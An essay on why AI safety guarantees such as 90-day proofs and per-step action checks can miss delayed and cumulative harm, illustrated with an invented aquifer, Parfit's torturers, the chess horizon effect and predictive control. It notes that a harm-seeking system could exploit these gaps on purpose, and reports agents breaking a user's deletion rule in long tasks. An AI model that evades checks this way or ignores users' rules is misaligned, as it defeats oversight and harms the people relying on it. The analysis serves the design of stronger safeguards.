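# Safety guarantees that miss delayed and cumulative harm

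## What a safety guarantee covers and how harm can escape it

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a statement that the system's behaviour will stay within certain limits, backed by a mathematical proof or a bound on the probability of failure. Engineers work to strict safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and several research programmes now aim for comparable standards for AI systems that act on their own.

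Some safety guarantees cover a fixed period, such as the next 90 days. Others cover one action at a time. The system proposes an action, a checker compares it with the rules, and only actions that pass go ahead. Either kind of guarantee can be correct and still fail to prevent serious harm, because the harm may occur after the 90 days or build up from actions that each passed the check.

### World model, specification and verifier

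*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a common framework for guarantees of this kind, in which the AI comes with three further parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

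In the formal version, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next action given everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modeller may not know the right probabilities. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, for instance the probability that a reservoir never runs dry. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if it falls within a permissible range.

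Under these definitions, a specification applies to the whole policy, so it need not be limited to single actions or a fixed number of days. A guarantee misses delayed or cumulative harm when the particular specification someone writes leaves it out, and a stronger verifier cannot fix that. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a sound proof short enough for humans to read and check. If the specification covers only the next 90 days, even a level 10 proof does not rule out harm after that.

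Their definition has one requirement aimed at late effects. The world model should include all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the pessimistic side. This is hard to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and describes sound abstractions of physical laws, one route to them, as still challenging to construct. Even when met, the requirement gives only partial protection because it covers only effects relevant to the specification. If the specification concerns only the first 90 days, an effect on day 301 is not relevant to it, so a world model that ends on day 90 meets the requirement.

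As formal proofs become easier to produce, it matters more who writes the specification and how carefully. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes a plan for fleets of AI agents to produce these proofs at scale. Ammann expects that people will then mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans must audit carefully. The programme starts with cybersecurity and lists water and wastewater operations among its possible applications.

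### Steps, runs and two kinds of property

A step is one action and the state that follows it. A run is the whole sequence of states and actions a system produces; many AI papers call it a trajectory. The horizon is how far ahead a plan, proof or test extends, measured in time or steps.

Computer scientists sort requirements on runs into two classes, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the formal definitions that follow. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs it allows. A safety property is one whose every violation shows within a finite time. In symbols, $P$ is a safety property if for every run $\sigma$

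$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i \beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any infinite continuation. "The stock of water never falls below 400 units" is a safety property. Once the stock has fallen below 400, no later recovery undoes the violation.

A liveness property is one that no finite stretch of a run can violate, such as "the aquifer eventually refills". After fifty dry years, the aquifer could still refill in the fifty-first. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property, because "refills within five years" is violated if the aquifer hasn't refilled by the end of the fifth year. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a mixed requirement such as "stay above 400 and eventually refill" can always be split into one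 of each. The split is useful because the two parts need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that every step preserves, while a liveness proof needs a measure of the distance left to the goal that shrinks during the run but cannot shrink forever.

The number $i$ in the definition has no upper limit. A violation in year 300 counts as much as one on day 3, so the formal notion of safety already covers delayed harm. The guarantee misses such harm only when someone proves or tests the property over a finite horizon and the harm comes later, and finite horizons are routine. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) notes that developers typically train and evaluate reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward, on episodes of finite length, but often expect them to continue the task indefinitely.

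Alpern and Schneider turn a program that finishes into an infinite run by repeating its last state forever. This is harmless for a program, but a world model that freezes at shutdown leaves out later physical changes, such as groundwater that keeps moving after the pump controller has stopped. Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, for the most important requirements of any kind, so a safety specification in their sense may also contain liveness properties.

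### An aquifer with a 90-day proof

Take an invented aquifer that holds at most 1,000 units of water and starts full. It regains 8 units a day, and any surplus overflows. An AI runs the pumps and may take up to 10 units a day. It can raise the pumping rate at once but cut it by only 0.1 units a day, say because the farms that use the water need time to adjust. Below 400 units, salt water enters. If $s_t$ is the stock at the end of day $t$ and $p_t$ the amount pumped that day, then

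$$s_t = \min(1000,\; s_{t-1} + 8 - p_t), \qquad 0 \le p_t \le 10, \qquad p_t \ge p_{t-1} - 0.1.$$

The operator has two safeguards. Before pumping starts, a verifier must prove that the stock will stay at or above 400 for 90 days. A daily check then compares each day's pumping with the maximum of 10.

If the AI pumps 10 units every day, it passes the daily check every time. The 90-day proof is also valid, since the stock falls by 2 units a day and stands at 820 on day 90. The stock reaches exactly 400 on day 300, then drops to 398 on day 301, and the salt comes in.

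The world model in this story is exact and the proof is sound. A more pessimistic world model would not have helped. If the verifier allows for recharge as low as 7 units a day, the worst case on day 90 is 730 units and the proof still succeeds, even though salt water arrives on day 201 in that worst case.

Checks like the daily one already exist as products for AI agents. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service from Amazon's cloud business that uses automated reasoning to block an agent's tool calls (its requests to other software) when they violate a company's policies. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that the service also searches the rules for gaps and conflicts, including combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. The aquifer AI, however, does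 its harm by using a single permission 301 times.

### Deferred harm and accumulated harm

Constant pumping at 10 gets past the 90-day proof because the harm is deferred until after the horizon. It also gets past the daily check because the harm accumulates over steps that the check permits individually. Deferred harm and accumulated harm can each occur without the other.

If the same aquifer starts at 500 units instead of 1,000, pumping 10 a day breaks the limit on day 51. That is within the 90 days, so the verifier finds the violation and there is no proof. The daily check still passes every day, because the harm is cumulative, but none of it is deferred. In a second example, the harm is deferred but doesn't accumulate. The aquifer is full and the pumps take a sustainable 8 units a day, but on day 5 the AI makes a single mistake and flushes a tank of solvent into the ground. The solvent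 takes 200 days to reach the wells, so a 90-day proof that the well water stays clean would succeed.

The two harms need different fixes. A longer horizon would reveal the harm from the solvent, as would a check that traced the consequences of each action for years. That check would still permit the pumping, because one day at 10 units, followed by the fastest cut the rules allow, never takes the stock below 979. Repeated pumping drains the aquifer, and catching that requires limiting a total or proving something about the whole policy, since individually safe steps can be unsafe in combination.

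One reason to limit a guarantee to 90 days is that confidence in the world model declines over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy with a valid proof over $n$ steps will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand per day, this lower bound is about 91% over 90 days and 74% over 301. Shorter horizons also make verification easier.

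They suggest handling short horizons by authorising the system for a limited period, verifying it again at the end, and shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode if the new proof fails. This works for the aquifer, but only because the refusal comes early enough to act on. The renewals on days 90 and 180 succeed, the one on day 270 fails, and the 460 units still in the ground leave enough time to slow the pumps.

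Even a small risk accumulates over repeated opportunities. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* that if an agent that has not yet broken a rule always has at least probability $\epsilon$ of breaking one at the next opportunity, the chance of a violation within $n$ opportunities is at least $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. At 1% per opportunity, the chance reaches 95% after 300 opportunities. The result depends on the risk staying above a fixed minimum. If the risk shrinks fast enough over time, a violation need not become certain.

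Their experiments also bear on whether such failures require a hostile system. A user gives an agent a rule, such as to ask before deleting any email, and after a long stretch of ordinary conversation resumes the task without repeating the rule. Nobody attacks the agent or tries to trick it. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, finished the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.0% when the user restated the rule on resuming the task.

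These cases involve a neglected rule, not slow depletion, so they are only indirect evidence about aquifers. But the aquifer example hardly depends on them, because its "AI" could be a single line of code that sets the pumps to 10, with no goals and no representation of the salt limit. A system that did aim at harm could use the same two gaps on purpose.

### What to ask of a guarantee

A safety guarantee can't be evaluated until it states when it applies, so the first things to establish are how long it lasts and what happens after it expires. The aquifer guarantee lasts 90 days, and how well this protects the aquifer depends heavily on whether the pumps then need a new proof or can keep running without one. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, recommends that a specification state what it protects, which situations are hazardous,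 when its conditions apply and how much the agent may do on its own authority.

A safety guarantee also applies to a particular unit, which might be a tool call, a day, a session or an entire run. The daily check evaluates each day's pumping separately, so slow depletion can get past it.

A guarantee can miss harm that follows from the state a plan leaves behind. According to the survey, a robot can complete its task and still leave a person or an appliance in danger. A state can also look acceptable when failure is already unavoidable. On day 295 the aquifer holds 410 units, which is above the limit. But reducing the pumps from 10 to 8 takes 20 days and uses another 19 units, so the stock will fall to 391 or lower, below the limit, whatever the AI does. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), a paper on guardrails for AI agents, defines the safe set as the states from which some policy can avoid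 failure at all later times. With the pumps at 10, a stock of 420 is inside that set and a stock of 410 is outside. A finite guarantee can address this with a terminal condition, which is a requirement on the state in which the plan ends.

Finally, a guarantee's coverage depends on what it adds up. The daily check keeps no running total. A limit on total withdrawals in excess of recharge would have kept the salt out, provided the AI began to slow the pumps before the total passed 581 units. It also matters whose withdrawals the total includes, because two operators with separate permits for 5 units a day drain the aquifer as fast as one operator with a permit for 10.

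## Checking whether safe steps add up to a safe run

Deriving a limit on the whole run from a limit on each step requires working out how the steps combine. If each step has a small chance of breaking a rule, probability theory shows how to combine those chances. The aquifer case is harder because every step obeys the rules and the run still does harm.

### Small risks taken many times

If each step fails with probability $e$ and the failures are independent, a run of $N$ steps contains at least one failure with probability

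$$1-(1-e)^N.$$

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will fail somewhere in a 14-step task 51% of the time. At 99% per step, failure becomes more likely than not by step 69, and at 99.9%, by step 693.

Tiny risks also add up. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. If there are many reactors with many components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, it won't take many days to run that risk a million times. By then, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%, assuming the risks are independent.

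Failures often aren't independent, since one faulty sensor can spoil every step that relies on it. The union bound covers this case. Whatever the dependence between steps, the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the per-step chances:

$$P(\text{any failure}) \le e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_N.$$

For 14 steps with a 5% risk each, the bound is 70%. The true risk could be as low as 5%, if the steps all fail together or not at all, or as high as 70%, if no run ever contains two failures. The bound is most useful for setting a per-step limit from a target for the whole run. For example, keeping each day's risk below 1 in 30,000 is enough to keep the risk over 300 days below 1%. With larger risks the bound soon becomes useless, and at 5% per step it reaches 100% after 20 steps.

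If the chance of failure at each step is at most $e$ given that every earlier step succeeded, then the chance of failure over a run of $N$ steps is at most $1-(1-e)^N$, even if the steps aren't independent. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound of $(1-\epsilon)^n$ for an imperfect world model. This bound is right if $\epsilon$ limits the risk of a model error at each step after an error-free history. If $\epsilon$ is only an average over all possible histories, the guaranteed lower bound is $1-n\epsilon$. With a risk of one in a thousand per day, the two bounds differ by only about four percentage points after 301 days, but after 1,000 days they are 37% and zero. Anyone who quotes a per-step risk in a guarantee should say whether it assumes an error-free history or is averaged over all histories.

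To show that a run will probably fail, one needs a minimum risk per step, as in Shen and colleagues' result, rather than any of these upper limits.

### When every step passes

With a per-step failure rate of zero, every formula above gives a run-level risk of zero. Yet the pumps never broke the daily rule and the salt came in. Stewart, in *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification*, calls this situation "ethical non-closure". Let $C(a)$ be true when action $a$ passes the per-step check, and let $V(T)$ be true when the run $T$ has an impermissible outcome. Non-closure means that some run exists with

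$$C(a_i)=\text{true for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad V(T)=\text{true}.$$

Stewart also claims that in such cases no function of the pass or fail verdicts can determine whether the run is in violation. This is correct for the aquifer. Pumping 8 units a day for 301 days leaves it full, while pumping 10 a day leaves it at 398. Both runs produce 301 passes, so anyone who sees only the verdicts must judge them alike and will be wrong about one of them.

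But the claim doesn't follow from the definition. Suppose a clinic gives every scan at the same radiation dose, the check passes any scan done correctly, and a patient's limit is 20 scans. The twenty-first scan passes the check but exceeds the limit. This is non-closure, but counting the passes reveals the violation. The claim holds only where two runs with identical verdicts can end differently. It also assumes a fixed check that uses only the action as input. If the check also measured the water level, it could block the pumping before the damage was done, and a full set of passes would then mean a safe run.

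Stewart offers three conditions that, when all are met, suggest per-step checks may be enough. Stewart describes these conditions, which vary in strength, as heuristics rather than theorems.

- *Observability* requires that an auditor can tell whether an action complies from what is visible at the time, without access to the system's accumulated memory. The aquifer meets this condition, since each day's pumping is in plain view, and it fails anyway.
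- *Decomposability* requires that the verdicts alone determine whether the run complies. The clinic meets this one, and its patients can still exceed their limit.
- *Monotonicity* requires that adding a compliant action to a compliant run always leaves the run compliant. This is enough without the other two. If the empty run is compliant, so is the run after one passing step, then after two, and so on by induction.

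Monotonicity nearly restates what one wants to prove, but it is useful because it turns a question about whole runs into one about adding a single step, which a verifier can examine.

The paper's real cases give weaker support than its logic does. In one, a healthcare algorithm predicted patients' costs accurately, but Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than other patients with the same risk score. Stewart concedes that this is not a pure case of non-closure. The algorithm used cost as a stand-in for health, so it predicted the wrong thing for each patient, although it took a comparison across many patients to expose the flaw. The other case is video recommendation that leads users to extreme content, but researchers still dispute how much of this the algorithms cause.

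### Harms that add, multiply, peak or depend on order

Stewart's clearest example is a hiring process with three stages. A rule requires a protected group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the majority's. Each pass rate below is the share of people reaching that stage who passed it.

| Stage | Protected group | Majority | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Résumé screening | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
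| Skills assessment | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Interview | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Whole process | 0.235 | 0.461 | 0.51 |

The last stage's ratio is actually 0.797, which rounds to 0.80 but narrowly fails the rule. Changing 0.51 to 0.512 fixes the example and leaves the overall ratio at 51%. Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, the process hires about 461 from the majority and 236 from the protected group. The rates multiply because each stage selects from the applicants who passed the previous one.

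Stewart concludes from this that per-stage compliance cannot guarantee overall compliance, since $\theta^n$ is smaller than $\theta$ for any threshold $\theta$ between 0 and 1. So the same threshold won't work at both levels, but a stricter one for each stage can. If each of the three stages must reach 92.9%, the cube root of 80% rounded up, the whole process is certain to reach 80%. Stewart writes that the argument would need revision if per-action metrics could provably bound the disparity over a run, as they can in this example.

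How much stricter the per-step limit must be depends on how harm combines across steps. Stewart lists products, sums, maxima and order-dependent harms, and states that with any of them a run can break the limit even if every step complies. This is wrong for maxima, because if no step is louder than 80 decibels, the whole run stays within 80 decibels.

| How harm combines | What a per-step limit ensures over $N$ steps | Per-step limit that protects the run |
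| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum (water lost) | Total of at most $N$ times the limit | The permitted total divided by $N$ |
| Product (share kept at each stage) | At least $\theta^N$ | The $N$th root of the required share |
| Maximum (peak noise) | Peak no higher than the limit | The same limit |
| Order-dependent | Nothing in general | None, unless the check takes account of earlier steps |

For sums and products, the stricter limit works only if someone knows $N$ in advance. As the run gets longer, the permitted loss per step shrinks toward zero. If an aquifer has to last indefinitely, the permitted loss is zero, so pumping can't exceed the 8 units a day that flow back in.

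The order of the steps can matter even where the harm looks like a simple sum. The AI might pump 3,505 units over 400 days, with 301 days at 10 units and one day at each of the 99 levels from 0.1 to 9.9. If it starts low and works its way up, the aquifer is full during the early days and most of the recharge overflows. By the end, the aquifer holds 379 units and salt has entered it. If the AI instead pumps 10 units a day for 150 days, steps down through the 99 levels, and then pumps 10 a day for the remaining 151, the low days come when the aquifer has room to refill, and the stock never drops below 681 units.

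### Steps whose harm nobody can notice

Water is easy to measure, so each day's pumping clearly removes some. Philosophers have worked on a harder version, in which no single step seems to do any harm. In Parfit's best-known case, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim could notice, but by the end the victim is in severe pain. The torturers then rearrange the machines so that each of them presses one button, which turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but the torturers can now defend themselves as follows.

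1. No press of a button makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.
2. An act cannot be wrong because of its effects on people if none of them could ever notice a difference.
3. So none of the torturers acts wrongly.

Parfit takes the conclusion to be absurd and rejects the second premise. The premise is appealing because of the assumption that a pain cannot get worse if the sufferer could not possibly notice the change. Parfit shows that this assumption conflicts with the assumption that "at least as bad as" is transitive. If each turn of the switch makes the pain no worse, then by transitivity the pain after a thousand turns is no worse than at the start. But the pain after a thousand turns is severe, so one of the two assumptions must be false.

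Parfit argues that pain can worsen unnoticed. In a late talk, he supports this with an experiment in which a bell rings every five seconds and volunteers report whether their pain has just increased. They might answer "no" every time and still be in much worse pain after a few minutes, just as one can't see a clock's hour hand move. On this view, each step does real harm and the harms add up, so a torturer who adds a thousandth of a severe pain to each of a thousand victims does as much harm as one who inflicts all of it on a single person.

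Someone who instead gives up transitivity must accept that each press adds no harm. Only the set of presses does harm, and each press is wrong because it belongs to a set that does great harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987) objects to Parfit's reliance on transitivity and to his use of pain as the standard example of harm. The second objection matters for safety specifications because many quantities they limit, such as litres or doses, add up whether or not anyone can feel the difference.

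The two ways of assigning harm also give different answers when a single torturer turns up one morning and the victims are already, from natural causes, in about as much pain as 500 turns would produce. The torturer presses the button once. This press is as bad as any on an ordinary day if we judge it by its effect, but not bad at all if we judge it by membership of a harmful group, because there is no group. Parfit is inclined to think the press wrong but prefers to argue from what groups do together, since more people accept that. For a physical limit, the effect of the act is the better guide. If a drought has drawn the aquifer down to 401 units, a day of pumping that removes 2 more lets in the salt, even though the pumps did not cause the drought.

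Blaming each step only for the difference it makes can also miss harm that steps cause together. Parfit describes two people who shoot a third at the same moment, where either shot alone would have killed. Neither shot made a difference, so by this measure neither person did any harm. Similarly, after the pumps have run for 320 days at 10 units a day, the aquifer holds 360 units. Putting back any one day's 10 units would raise it to 370, still below the limit, so no single day's pumping counts as causing the breach. Dividing the damage equally among the days avoids a total of zero, but Parfit shows that equal shares also mislead. If four people standing on a platform are enough to save a hundred miners, a fifth who joins them gets credit for twenty lives, even though the other four would have saved everyone.

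### The self-torturer

The torturers are many people, but an AI system that takes a thousand small steps is closer to the case in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990), where one person makes all the choices and bears all the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls a series of choices a "dynamic choice problem" if it serves someone's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well.

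Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* describes a device that gives its wearer a constant electric shock. She may turn it up one setting at a time and gets $100,000 for each turn, but she can never turn it down. Adjacent settings feel the same to her. Three claims then seem true.

1. Offered any single increase, she would take the money.
2. At some high setting she would give back all the money, and more, to return to the start.
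3. There is nothing irrational in these preferences, separately or together.

Standard theories of rational choice can't accept all three, because they require preferences to be transitive and hers run in a circle.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy reply that each increase has an expected cost. Suppose she tries the settings in different orders and describes each one. The lowest and highest feel different, so her descriptions must shift somewhere in between. At one setting, she might describe the pain as moderate in 3.7% of trials and as slight in the rest, while at the next setting the share of "moderate" answers rises to 4%. If she would give up $50 million to avoid going from slight to moderate pain, that shift of 0.3 percentage points has an expected cost of $150,000, and she should refuse the $100,000.

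Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that this captures what she cares about, which may be only how she feels now. They also describe a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of cancer. Every choice looks the same, so the theory allows only never smoking or always smoking, yet smoking a few and then quitting seems reasonable.

For someone writing a safety limit, the expected-cost reply is still the most useful, because it puts a number on each step. Suppose the operator doesn't know where the salt limit lies and thinks it equally likely to be anywhere from 300 to 500 units. Each day of removing 2 units within that range then has a 1% chance, judged in advance, of being the day the salt comes in. This method stops helping in the smoker's case, because a rule that assigns every cigarette the same expected cost permits either all of them or none. Allowing only a few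 requires a limit on the number.

Quinn's answer was that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point before she starts and keep to it, since a plan that correctly foresaw everything that has happened still binds her. A turn is wrong only if it goes beyond the plan, so this answer assigns no harm to a single turn. It is hard to explain, though, why the plan binds her when one more turn would feel the same and pay $100,000. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) therefore examines when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. The problem is smaller for a machine, because engineers can fix the stopping point in hardware.

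Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution relies on the vagueness of many projects, which have no exact point at which they succeed or fail. A person writing a book can always read one more newspaper article and still finish, but can't do so every time. They conclude that a pattern of actions can be irrational even if no single action in it is, so one turn of the dial need not do any definite harm. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) disputes this and treats the wish to avoid pain as a matter of degree. On that view, each turn does some harm, and a few increases in pain may be worth the money even when a larger number are not.

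They also describe an amnesiac self-torturer who, at each stage, has forgotten the earlier stages and has no reason to expect more. Taking the money is sensible each time, but he ends up in agony. The daily check on the aquifer likewise doesn't account for earlier or later days, so it passes day 301 as readily as day 1.

### When a check on each step is enough

A per-step check protects a whole run if harm depends only on the current state and the permitted steps never lead out of a set of safe states. The run must start in this set, and every state in the set must be harmless and have at least one permitted action. Every permitted action must also keep the run in the set, whatever the world model allows to happen next. Because every step then ends in the set, the run stays safe however long it lasts. Proving that a system never leaves such a set can be difficult, and there are specific methods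 for doing it.

The aquifer needs only a better daily check. Let $D(p)$ be the amount of water it would still lose if the pumps slowed from $p$ as fast as the rules allow. The new check permits a day's pumping only if

$$s_t \ge 400 + D(p_t).$$

At 10 units a day, $D$ is 19, so the stock at the end of the day must be at least 419. The AI can pump at full rate through day 290, when the stock is 420. On day 291 the check blocks 10 units, which would leave 418, but allows 9.9. If the AI then keeps cutting the pumping rate by 0.1 a day until the rate reaches 8, the stock settles at 401. The check always allows the AI to slow down, so the AI always has an allowed move. The check still covers one day at a time, but it uses the water level as well as the pumping rate.

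The "state" has to include everything that affects later harm, such as solvent still on its way to the wells. Where harm depends on a total, the state has to include that total. Privacy budgets track one to limit what many separate queries reveal. The state must also cover everyone who draws on the same stock, or an operator can get around the check by splitting one withdrawal between two accounts.

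Whether per-step checks are enough depends on the world the system acts on as much as on the system. Stewart attributes their failure largely to features of the AI, such as memory, planning and delegation, and says they can govern a system like a spam filter, which judges each email separately. But pumps fixed at 10 units have none of those features and still drain the aquifer, because the water loss accumulates from step to step.

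If recharge is random, there may be no check that can rule out the aquifer ever leaving the safe set. Suppose that if the aquifer has stayed in the set so far, its chance of leaving on the next day is at most one in 10,000. The chance that it leaves at some point is then at most 3.6% over a year and at most 67% over 30 years.

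## Choosing how far ahead to look

The improved daily check on the aquifer looks ahead by counting the water the aquifer will lose while the pumps slow down. Many planners and verifiers look ahead a fixed number of steps, and someone has to choose that number. If it is too small, they miss harm that comes later. And if a system chooses its own actions, the actions that score best over those steps may be the ones that delay harm until just after them.

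### The horizon effect in chess

A chess program that searches every line of play six plies deep (a ply is one move by one side) may find that it will lose its queen on the sixth. Sacrificing a rook first delays the loss of the queen to the eighth ply, which the search doesn't reach. Losing a rook scores better than losing a queen, so the program gives up the rook and then loses the queen as well. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) named this the horizon effect. It occurs because of how the rule that ends the search interacts with the formula that scores the position where the search ends.

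*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) describes a position in which Black's pawns are about to win White's bishop on a4, and White cannot save it. A program plays White and searches three plies ahead.

1. It tries retreating the bishop to b3. Black's pawn advances to c4 and attacks the bishop again. Whatever White does on the third ply, the bishop is lost, and the program scores the line that way.
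2. It tries pushing a pawn to e5 first, which attacks a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material stays level, so Black's best reply is to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop to b3, and the three plies are over. No capture now wins the bishop, so the program scores it as saved at the price of a pawn.
3. The program plays the pawn move and Black takes the pawn. The threat of c4 is still there. The program now finds that it can "save" the bishop again by giving up a rook for a black bishop.

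Berliner had seen programs go on like this for five or six moves in a row, turning a winning position into a hopeless one.

The standard remedy is to search unstable positions further with a quiescence search, which keeps following captures after the last regular ply until the position is quiet. Without it, a program searching one ply would take a rook with its queen even if the opponent could take the queen next. The program in Berliner's example already had a quiescence search, but it failed because it followed only captures, and the move that traps the bishop, c4, is not a capture.

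Some programs of the time also searched their preferred line two plies deeper before playing it. This exposes the trick with the pawn, but not a threat that takes two moves to carry out, and Berliner concluded that shifting the horizon does not adequately solve the problem. He suggested keeping a description of every threat the search has found and checking for those threats in the deeper search. The same idea would help with safety checks. If a planner rejects one plan because of harm on day 80 and accepts another, a checker can simulate the second plan beyond day 90 to see whether it prevents the harm or only postpones it.

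An opponent who knows about the horizon can exploit it. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), first published in German in 1983, describes a lost position in which White could have captured a cornered knight but moved the king away instead. A chess computer of the time then gave up two pawns, one after the other, to delay the knight's capture beyond its horizon, and the game ended in a draw. Modern engines search far enough to avoid such blunders. In another of Friedel's test positions, an engine wins easily with only a thousandth of a second per move.

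### Plan, act and plan again

Model predictive control, a common engineering method, also looks ahead a fixed number of steps. *Dynamic Energy Management* (Moehle, Busseti and colleagues, 2019) describes three stages that the controller repeats every period.

1. Forecast the unknown quantities, such as demand and prices, for the next $N$ periods.
2. Find the cheapest plan for those $N$ periods.
3. Carry out the first step of the plan and discard the rest.

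The next plan starts from the new state and extends one period further, so the controller can run indefinitely while always planning $N$ periods ahead. Because each plan uses fresh information, the method often works well even with poor forecasts.

Each plan, however, ignores everything after its last step. Energy left in a battery at that point earns nothing within the plan, so the best plan uses it up, as *Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Microgrids* (2026) explains. For this reason, Jiang and Powell (2014), in *Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage*, expect a forced "sell-off" at the end of the day, even though the leftover energy would be worth money the next morning.

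Whether the depletion happens depends on how much of each plan the controller carries out. In *An optimal home energy management system for modulating heat pumps* (2020), a controller that planned 24 hours ahead and carried out all 24 left the storage empty at the end of every plan. Planning 36 hours ahead and carrying out the first 24 largely fixed this. Planning 24 hours ahead and carrying out only the first 6 did almost as well.

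Jiang and Powell suggest ending the plan where the sell-off does little damage, for instance just after a period of high prices, when the battery would be nearly empty anyway. Another option is to add a terminal condition or assign a value to the leftover energy, so that keeping some is worthwhile.

In *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control*, Melhani, Grüne and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a simulated Covid wave, using a model fitted to Italian data from early 2021. Their controller sets the vaccination rate and how much people mix, from hard lockdown to fully open. It minimises a combined measure of lost economic output, deaths and hospital load above 25,000 patients. The researchers computed complete plans of 30, 60, 90 and 120 days from the same starting point. All four begin with the same hard lockdown, and each reopens too early as its last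 day approaches, because infections after that day add nothing to the measure it minimises.

Replanning every day fixes this, because the controller always discards the part of the plan that reopens too early. With 35-day plans, the controller kept the lockdown going for about 45 days, longer than any single plan. Hospital numbers peaked at 22,859. Over 149 simulated days, horizons of 7 to 70 days gave total costs within 0.15% of each other.

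The simulation was a fairly easy test, though. As Melhani and colleagues point out, it starts with hospitals close to the limit, so even a one-week plan includes a lockdown. They leave model and measurement errors to later work. They conclude that governments need a planning window longer than the incubation and generation periods combined, but their own figures give this little support, since 7-day plans cost only 0.15% more than the best.

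Replanning can't help if the first step already makes the harm unavoidable. Suppose the aquifer AI makes a new plan every day, choosing the one that pumps the most water over the next 10 days while keeping the stock at or above 400 units for those days. On the morning of day 291 the stock is 420. Pumping 10 units a day for 10 days would bring it to exactly 400, so this plan is allowed, and the AI carries out its first day. The stock is now 418, one unit less than the AI needs to slow the pumps in time, so salt will enter whatever it plans later.

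A 20-day horizon prevents this. Any allowed 20-day plan keeps the stock at or above 400 for the 19 days that remain after its first day. Slowing the pumps as fast as possible over those 19 days uses no more water than the plan does, so it also keeps the stock at or above 400. The pumps can then drop to 8 units, which the recharge replaces, so the stock need never fall again.

The horizon therefore has to cover the time the system needs to correct its course, as well as the longest delay between an action and its harm, such as the solvent's 200 days. Developers may shorten the horizon in training for a different purpose, to weaken an AI system's incentive to plan harm across many steps.

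### The turnpike property

Control theorists use the turnpike property to explain why fairly short horizons often work. On a long trip, a driver takes local roads to the motorway, stays on it most of the way and leaves it near the destination, so a longer trip mostly adds motorway driving. Similarly, when a planning problem has the turnpike property, its best plans for long horizons approach one operating state, stay near it for most of the time and may leave it near the end. More exactly, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a number $C$, the same for every horizon, such that the best plan is within $\varepsilon$ of that state in all but at most $C$ steps.

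If $C$ is 30 days, a 60-day plan might spend half its time away from the operating state, but a 360-day plan spends at most a twelfth. The plan is away from that state at the start, while the system moves toward it, and at the end, when the plan uses up whatever is left. Once the horizon is long enough to separate these phases, the ending has little influence on the first step, which is the only one the controller carries out. Melhani and colleagues observe this pattern in their simulations but do not prove that their epidemic model has the property.

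The operating state can also be a repeating cycle. In *Grid-Compatible Flexibility from Multi-Energy Systems via Cyclic-Terminal Economic MPC*, Azzam, Schwenkel and colleagues (2026) simulated a campus energy system whose best pattern repeats every day. Without a terminal condition, the system's running cost came close to that of the best daily cycle only when the horizon covered several days.

Their results also show a gap in the protection. The best daily cycle hardly uses one of the heat stores, yet the controller moved that store's level across much of its range because the objective didn't penalize doing so. The turnpike argument gives reason to expect a quantity to stay near its best value only if the objective penalizes departures from that value. If an objective counts the water sold but not the water left in the ground, a long horizon gives no reason to expect the aquifer to stay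 full.

### A test for whether the horizon is long enough

People usually choose a horizon by convention, or by trying several and seeing when the results stop changing. Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024), in *How long is long enough?*, give an exact test for energy storage that buys and sells at market prices. They distinguish three lengths of time:

- The *decision horizon* is the part of the plan that the operator will carry out, such as the next 24 hours.
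- The *planning horizon* is the full length of the plan.
- A planning horizon is a *forecast horizon* if the decisions it gives for the decision horizon remain optimal over an unlimited future, whatever prices follow the end of the plan.

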